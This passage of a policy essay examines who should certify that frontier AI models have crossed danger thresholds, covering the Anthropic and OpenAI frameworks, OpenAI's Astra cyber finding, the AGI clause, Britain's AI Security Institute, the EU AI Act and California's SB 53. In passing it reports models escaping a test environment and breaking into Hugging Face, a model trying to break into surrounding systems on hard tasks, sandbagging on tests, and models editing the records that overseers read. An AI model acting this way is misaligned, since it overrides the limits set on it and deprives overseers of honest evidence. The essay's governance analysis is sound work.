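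OpenAI's equivalent threshold is much higher. OpenAI would call a model Critical for self-improvement if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. A company progressing three times as fast as before could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's.

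Someone has to estimate all these rates, including what would have happened without AI. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded in its log of changes to the policy that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the previous version of the threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, much as it would have if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response to doubt, since writing an unnecessary report does little harm compared with missing a real danger.

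### What Anthropic's certificate now triggers

Anthropic used to commit not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy now lists the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself separately from those it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

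If Anthropic has a highly capable model, it must still delay in only two situations. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are taking strong precautions, it must delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither rule applies when a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic may still pause and would "strongly consider" doing so.

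A finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold now has weaker consequences than it would have had in 2025. This could make officers more honest, because they have less reason to deny a crossing if admitting it will not halt the company. But outsiders now get only more information and perhaps an external review from such a finding, whereas the old policy promised them that the company would stop until it had safeguards.

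### OpenAI: a committee advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI divides the work differently:

1. Staff run automated tests on a model. OpenAI has chosen in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. It weighs them with all the other evidence, so a score doesn't settle the matter.
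3. The group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, finds that it hasn't, or asks for deeper research, such as attacks on the model by human experts.
4. If the model has crossed, the group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision.

A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The Safety Advisory Group has less power, because management appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by failing to act. That avoids a stalemate like the one in Rome in 431 BC, but it also means that a decision can go ahead if the group says nothing. Management also decides on changes to the framework, after hearing the group's advice.

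In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the research leaders for each type of risk all report to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that separate people now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. This might bring more expertise to each subject, but could also make it harder to see how the risks combine.

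### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a finding

In the summer of 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive the Critical label. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated its abilities.

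| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 7 August | Announced this and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |

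A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) came from automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than the company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected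 browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is impressive evidence, but it covers fewer systems than the trigger's wording suggests. OpenAI described expert tests on one browser and one operating system, and inferred that Astra could attack "many" systems. It didn't specify which of the two definitions Astra had met, though its summary follows the first. A company that wanted to avoid a positive finding could have argued that tests on so few systems didn't prove the trigger had been met. OpenAI interpreted its rule in a way that led to a positive finding, and tests that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December supported the rating.

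### What the finding changed

In its 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason for stricter security and closer monitoring. This worked like a graded alert, with precautions starting 25 days before the company announced that the threshold had been met.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it covers, and describes "great cost and delays" from the new security rules. If the monitoring raises a highest-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Not all of these precautions were due to Astra. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI might have made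 many of the same changes without the threshold.

The main effect for users was on access, because OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to other defenders. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In another test, when the task was very hard or impossible, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

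It is debatable whether OpenAI strictly followed its rule to halt development. It continued smaller training runs under tighter controls, and it restarted the large one four days before announcing the finding. OpenAI could answer that in August it only suspected a Critical model, and that it had set the new safeguards by the time it was sure. But OpenAI itself decided that the danger was real and that its safeguards were sufficient, and it announced both conclusions on the same day. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had objected that the framework sets no required level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". This left OpenAI free to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable in Astra's case.

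OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not, and it judged Astra under the 2025 version. When it announced a revision in August, it discussed monitoring, alignment and security but mentioned no change in who decides. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the structured safety arguments it wants before major training runs. The final decision remains with the chief executive unless a later text changes the procedure.

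### Why developers might be the right certifiers

The best argument for self-certification is that the developer can test the model first. It has the model months before anyone else might, and it has the people who know how to get the most out of it in a test. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra one night and published it the next day. Its system for stopping models can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. An outside certifier would need access to a secret and possibly dangerous model, and giving more people access creates further risks. OpenAI had to plan security rules for its outside testers as well as for itself.

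Developers have also reported embarrassing findings about themselves. In 2024 Anthropic published a list of ways it had failed to follow its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these failures had created minimal risk at most. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that a rushed schedule produced worse tests. That may well be true, but most parties bound by a rule can't extend their own deadline after missing it.

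### Why their interests pull the other way

If a missed alarm does 50 times as much harm as a false one, a certifier who counts all the harm would declare an emergency once its probability reached 1/(1 + 50), or about 2 percent. Nearly all the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, whose products are delayed, but most of the harm from a missed one would fall on other people. If the developer expected to bear only a twenty-fifth of that harm, it would treat a missed alarm as just twice as bad as a false one and wait until the probability reached 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent. People at the company could cause this delay without lying, just by asking for a little more evidence each time.

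Self-certification is a weaker check when the developer can also amend the rule. A company that can redefine a threshold as it approaches may never have to decide whether it has crossed the original one, even if it makes the changes in good faith. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It revised the automated research threshold in April and again in July, while it was becoming harder to show that its models were below the threshold. Many of the changes look like honest attempts to define something difficult, and some gave the Trust more power. Anthropic publishes each change, and its board must approve it after consulting the Trust.

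OpenAI's delay of its Astra model is evidence that a developer will sometimes certify a danger against its own interest. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

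But the finding did OpenAI less harm than it might have. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wants to sell its models for defence against cyberattacks and regards those sales as a critical source of revenue, so certifying that Astra is extraordinarily good at hacking also helps to advertise it. A finding that a model could help make a biological weapon would appeal much less to customers. The Hugging Face break-in had also just shown OpenAI the damage that underestimating a model could do, which probably made it more worried than usual about missing a danger. The finding delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, told Axios that OpenAI's effort looked genuine but that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure, The Next Web reported. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

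The case also gives little evidence of how often developers miss or suppress a danger, since a company that wrongly clears a model has nothing to announce. Astra's working attack on a browser would have been hard to dismiss. A developer could much more easily conclude in good faith that a model has not crossed the automated research threshold, because that threshold depends on how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, and the company making that estimate holds most of the evidence for it.

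## Outside bodies that check claims about AI

When a developer holds the evidence about its own model, someone else can still judge what it shows. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of experts would check one of OpenAI's claims, but dropped the idea six months later. Britain has a government institute that tests models. The European Union and California have laws that set reporting duties and official roles.

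### The panel that was to verify artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's 2019 contract with OpenAI said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI alone would decide whether it had done so. The contract, which later became public as an exhibit in the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Lopatto and Field (2026).

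OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI under the contract, because the declaration would free it from its partner's claims. But when it declares that a model has crossed a danger threshold in its own safety framework, it faces delay and expense. So it had a reason to rate its models highly under the contract and modestly under the safety framework.

The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Futurism, that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming alone is hardly "most economically valuable work", so that declaration would have stretched the definition considerably. Microsoft had the opposite interest and could have sued. Some of its executives had thought the AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but Microsoft was far behind in AI in 2019 and signed anyway.

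In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder instead describes the test as an extra category, "Sufficient AGI", alongside the original definition. It reports that OpenAI's board would make the determination, but Microsoft had to approve the method. Microsoft's share of the profits was $92 billion, a figure that also appears as a target in planning documents disclosed in court (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026)).

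Even with a profit figure as the trigger, someone would have had to make a forecast, because the AI only had to be capable of generating the money. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, since a firm with few rivals can earn a great deal from a mediocre model, and a brilliant model sold at cost earns nothing. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* contrasts the clause with catastrophe bonds, which have moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a given place, and with biotech mergers that pay out if the American drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. Those triggers work partly because the weather station would record the same wind speed and the regulator would make the same decision if the contract didn't exist, whereas nobody was certifying AGI for any other reason.

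The companies brought in an outside certifier on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an "independent expert panel" now had to verify it. OpenAI (2025) listed what would follow:

- The agreement to share revenue with Microsoft would end, though OpenAI would spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire in 2030 in any case.
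- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

The last term matters as much as the panel because it removed much of what Microsoft would have lost from a declaration. But a lot of money still depended on the panel's decision, since OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

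The panel could reject a false claim that AGI had arrived, but if AGI arrived and OpenAI didn't declare it, the panel had nothing to verify and the payments continued by default. This suited Microsoft, and OpenAI could make a declaration whenever it liked, so the design made sense as a settlement between two companies, though it would have been a bad way to tell the public that AGI had arrived.

The companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or how they would choose the members (*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*). A week after the announcement, The Decoder complained in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* that AGI had no clear definition and that there was no sign of what criteria the panel would use. The announcement also set no deadline for a ruling and did not specify what evidence the panel would see, what majority it would need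 or whether the loser could appeal. The banks and investors that rule on credit defaults have obvious conflicts of interest, but they vote publicly under published rules.

Neither OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nor Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, seemed to think the question had a good answer. In February 2025 Nadella said that claiming an AGI milestone would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and suggested watching for world economic growth of 10 percent a year instead. In August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term".

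In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later they signed new terms. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost exclusivity. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, but Willison and The Verge both inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause had ended. No other reading seems plausible for the payments.

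| Terms | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approves | Able to earn early investors their maximum profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies | Not published |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None; payments stop in 2030 or at the cap |

The companies solved their certification problem by replacing the trigger with a date and a sum of money. This works when the only thing at stake is how two parties divide their income, but it helps little with a dangerous capability, which may arrive before or after the date.

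### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 1 December 2026 it published its most important finding so far about a developer's danger threshold. It had tested three OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network yet, into which it had deliberately built no weak route. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

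The institute said this supported OpenAI's view that both models are Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's framework. OpenAI had reached that conclusion about the first Astra three months earlier.

The two findings rest on different evidence. OpenAI's September announcement relied on the definition of a Critical cyber model that concerns unknown flaws. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute's result bears on the other definition, which concerns new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Someone who doubted OpenAI's tests would therefore have a separate reason to accept the rating, which is better than having the same test run twice.

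There are reasons to be cautious about generalizing from this result. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. No security staff were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, so "hardened" slightly overstates how well the target was protected. The test covered only one network, while the definition refers to "targets" in the plural. However, the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a test that a model passes every time can't show the limit of its abilities.

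*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in one set, compared with 17 percent for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

The finding does not have the legal effect on OpenAI that a declaration would have. The institute is a research organisation within a government department (AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)), and OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the company's chief executive. In Searle's terms, the finding is a report, like a famine classification. If the institute had concluded that Astra fell short of Critical, or that a model OpenAI had cleared was dangerous, OpenAI's own rating would have stood until the company changed it.

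The institute also depends on developers' cooperation for access to models. Developers have given it access by agreement, because the government gave it no statutory power to demand models when it was created. When OpenAI first suspected in August that Astra might be Critical, it promised to work with government agencies on testing. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute then had the model from 10 to 13 November, before its release. Only OpenAI could have supplied an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off. The institute needs access to the next model too, so it has some reason to avoid a dispute over this one, though nothing here suggests that it held back.

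OpenAI published its own Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and the institute's results followed two weeks later, when the model was already on sale. The institute tested the model early enough to inform the release, but the public had no outside opinion until after the release.

An outside tester has a harder job when the developer says that its model is safe. OpenAI had already announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, so the institute only had to agree. It is still unknown how the institute would handle a developer that denied a crossing and could refuse it access to the next model. The institute expects to test other companies' models on the same network.

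### The European Commission and its scientific panel

European law lets an outside body make a finding that binds the developer. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

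A model can enter the class in two ways:

1. The developer notifies the European Commission, within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
2. The Commission designates the model itself, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel.

The Commission chooses the panel's members, who must be experts independent of AI developers. The panel may send an alert, with facts and reasons, if it has reason to suspect that a model belongs in the class or poses a concrete and identifiable risk at European level. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model, require the developer to reduce the risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

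The panel's role is a little like the Roman Senate's, in that it can call for action but can't take it itself. WHO's emergency committees meet when the director-general convenes them, whereas the European panel can raise a concern without being asked by the Commission. The "reason to suspect" standard is low, which seems right for a step that only starts an inquiry.

The panel's weak point is its access to evidence, since experts outside the companies will know little beyond what the companies publish. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information on its behalf, but it has to justify the request, and the Commission may decline. An expert who has little evidence for a suspicion therefore needs the Commission's help to check it.

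The number of operations used to train a model is easy to check, but it measures the effort of training rather than the model's danger. A developer that found a way to train with fewer operations could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. Partly for this reason, the Commission can also designate a model based on what it can do and how many people use it. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

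Designation also establishes only that a model is of a kind that needs monitoring, not that an emergency has occurred, and most of the duties that follow are permanent. A serious incident report is closer to declaring an emergency, and the developer makes the first judgment about whether such an incident has occurred.

### California's incident reports

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, works almost entirely through such reports. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

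- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and harm such as death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that one incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour

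The developer classifies the incident, because its report has to explain why the event qualifies. Members of the public can also send reports. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public, but it does not certify incidents in a way that brings special powers into force. If a developer fails to report, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A court would then have to decide whether the event had met the definition, but this outside ruling depends on somebody learning about the incident first.

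In the summer of 2026, models escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. Without deaths, injuries or enormous losses, the first three categories would not apply to this incident. The fourth might, depending on whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely got past it, and on what the test was designed to bring out. OpenAI would be the first to answer both questions, and the wording is loose enough that a lawyer could argue either side in good faith.

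### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules like these would catch the incidents they are meant for. They wrote a framework of their own for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on rules from health, finance, aviation and other fields. They began with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

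1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is it in scope, or do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of control by the developer? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
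5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach the fourth or fifth level on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has one country suffered permanent damage that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

They then applied the steps to ten documented incidents. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

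| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised fake images without consent | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
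| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| An army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

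The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's part was clear, such as the espionage. The results about existing laws are more useful. The EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly do not require a developer to report until harm has occurred. But a developer that discovers its model has been stolen cannot see what the thieves do next. By the time anyone connects a death to the stolen model, it may be too late to act. Of SB 53's four categories, only the one on deception applies without confirmed harm. WHO's rules are stricter, requiring a government to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

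A report is a small burden on the developer and the state compared with a missed catastrophe, so even a low probability of catastrophe should justify one. The harm requirement may keep out trivial reports, but it would make more sense for a measure such as ordering a model's withdrawal.

Judging incidents one at a time can also miss severe harm that builds up from many smaller harms. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Each might count as a moderate harm, but the study argues that together they were severe. SB 53 counts deaths and damage from "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. European financial firms, by contrast, must count computer failures together if they share a root cause.

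Some harms are ongoing rather than separate incidents. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A problem like this has no starting date, so a trigger based on it would be on either all the time or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harm as banks treat fraud, by measuring the normal rate and raising the alarm when it rises abnormally. That seems sensible, but companies measure these harms differently, and a developer that sets its own baseline could set it high enough to avoid alarms.

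The study is better evidence that these gaps exist than that the new framework closes them. Its authors wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and scored them, with no separate list of right answers to check against. They accept that other assessors might judge some cases differently. The study covers only ten cases, and the last two in the table overlap because both draw on the same entry in a public database of AI incidents.

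The outcomes of two central cases also depended on the assessors' judgment. On the framework's scale, neither the fake images nor the psychological harm reached the fourth level in any single category of harm. Both scored three in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores. The study reports that both escalated on severity once the assessors looked at the incidents as a group. That may be the right answer, but a stricter reader of the same rules could have reached a different one in both cases.

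An outside certifier would also need more than the developers' data. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado argue that reports should be compulsory because developers see most hazards first and have the least reason to report them. But the Russian influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, so even an honest developer would have had nothing to report. According to Gomez and Machado, intelligence agencies and journalists found the campaigns.

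## What independence, speed and expertise an AI certifier would need

Almost any organization can call itself independent, fast and expert, so a drafter who wants someone other than the developer to certify an AI danger has to define each of these terms with a test that a candidate could fail.

### Independence

| Point | The certifier passes if |
|---|---|
| Appointment | No developer, and nobody who would gain powers from a declaration, can choose or dismiss most of its members |
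| Funding | Nobody with a stake in the answer can cut its budget |
| Financial interests | Members hold no shares or options in any developer |
| Later employment | Members may not join a developer for a fixed period after leaving |
| Access | It can test unreleased models and read logs without asking permission each time |
| Publication | It can announce its verdict without the developer's consent |

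Current arrangements pass some of these tests. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside groups would work on its premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, "cool off" periods, disputes and publication. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and in September it had published what it wanted outside assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. A certifier that had to wait before announcing an emergency would fail the last test, although a delay makes sense for a software flaw that attackers could exploit.

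The level of access also varies. Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the November agreements and thought the four groups credible, but judged that the agreements fall short of that pledge (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own risk teams, though this is still a plan.

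In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. A certificate can work on these terms because its users need the verdict more than the evidence, but only if they trust the certifier.

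METR also shows how hard it is to find experts without ties to AI companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic in 2023 on the first company policy with danger thresholds. Three years later, METR was assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, METR's policy director publicly warned that risk could now creep up gradually.

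A strict ban on past ties to developers would exclude METR and probably most others who can test these models, since they learned how by working for developers or with developers' permission. It seems better to let specialists with ties run the tests and give evidence, and to let only members without ties vote. The voters would depend on the specialists, much as judges depend on expert witnesses, but they could question them and call other specialists.

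### Speed

| Time allowed | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | OpenAI's control system stops a job's output after a halt order |
| 30 minutes | OpenAI's staff show that a top-priority alert is false, or pause the activity |
| 24 hours | A developer in California reports an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 2 days | A developer following the EU's code of practice reports serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
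| 72 hours | A developer in New York reports a safety incident (from January 2027) |
| 5 days | A developer following the EU's code reports a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 15 days | A developer in California reports any other critical safety incident |
| 30 days | An external reviewer comments on Anthropic's risk report |

The last period in the table is about 74,000 times as long as the first, but they measure different things. The 35 seconds in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* start only after someone orders a halt. The legal deadlines, including the European and New York ones that Zhang and colleagues list, are for developers to report what they already know. Only Anthropic's 30 days are for an outsider to make a judgment, and the company doesn't have to follow the reviewer's comments. Nothing in the table requires an outside body to decide whether a danger exists.

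A drafter could measure a certifier's speed with unannounced drills, timing each step from the request for access to the published answer. Testing may take less time than the rest of the process. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November 2026 and published its results 18 days later.

### Expertise

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call testing for dangerous abilities an immature science. Rewording a question can significantly change a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every way AI might do harm. They quote the British institute's 2024 admission that such tests cannot yet serve as a "certification" that a system is safe.

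The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial in which novices attempt the relevant work with or without the model.

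A model's failure on a test is good evidence of safety only if the model performed as well as it could. A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models could also distort evidence outside tests. As AI does more of a company's research, it may write the logs and summaries that a certifier reads, so the certifier needs raw records that the models cannot edit.

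A drafter could test for this skill too, by having someone train a set of models, hide a dangerous ability in some of them, and ask the certifier to identify those. If the certifier found all of 20 such models, the drafter could be 95 percent confident that its true detection rate for models of that kind was above 86 percent. The harmless models in the set would measure how often it raised false alarms. However, the test would cover only the ways of hiding an ability that its designers thought of.

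Some tests require secret information. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal that public auditors with security clearances should test a model's internals, while private firms audit the developer's security and management. Requiring clearances protects secrets, but it also lets a government decide who can certify.

### Where the requirements conflict

Evaluators who work on a developer's premises get evidence fastest and learn most about its models. But they also socialize with the people they judge and may want to work there. A long ban on later employment reduces the temptation to favor the developer, but would put off candidates who could earn far more at a developer. Careful testing can also delay certification, because a trial with novices can take months and a developer may have released another model by then.

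The right balance of independence, speed and expertise depends on the danger. A certifier of cyberattacks needs people on site and must answer within hours, even if that makes it less independent. One that judges whether research has accelerated can take weeks, so it has less excuse for relying on people with ties to the developer.

### Who would certify under recent proposals

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect binding international rules only after a crisis and want governments to prepare for one. They propose giving AI safety institutes formal crisis roles in advance. Governments would also prepare emergency powers, such as demanding data or temporarily restricting an AI system, that would take effect automatically when predefined conditions were met.

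Wilkinson and colleagues don't say who should certify that the conditions have occurred. Their proposal makes the institutes technical authorities but doesn't give them this decision, though they are the obvious candidates. Even if activation is automatic, someone still has to determine, for example, that an AI system and not an ordinary fault caused a power cut. The institutes would also have trouble getting evidence, because companies hold most of the data. As a stopgap, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that outsiders monitor models through public interfaces, but this would miss a danger that stays inside a company.

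Zhang and colleagues propose that China require developers to adopt danger thresholds and test for catastrophic risks before release. These requirements would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's emergency system, which come before response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues don't name a separate certifier. Developers would test their own models and might set their own thresholds, with regulators overseeing them.

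Many public AI services in China must already register and pass a security assessment before release, so regulators could refuse a model that failed the new tests. This check would not cover a model that a company used only internally. Zhang and colleagues accept that self-auditing can lead to underreporting, and they cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk tests.

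The clearest proposal for a certifier is the treaty by Scholefield and colleagues, which gives the role to an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes would set a limit on the computing power used in training and test any model above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the treaty's member states would have to make sure that development paused.

The treaty is less clear about what happens if the institutes are undecided. They "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which implies that development stops until they are. But states have to order a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which implies that development continues. The treaty's provisions also contain no rule for disagreements between institutes, such as the American and Chinese ones. Even the starting limit is open to dispute, since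 the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

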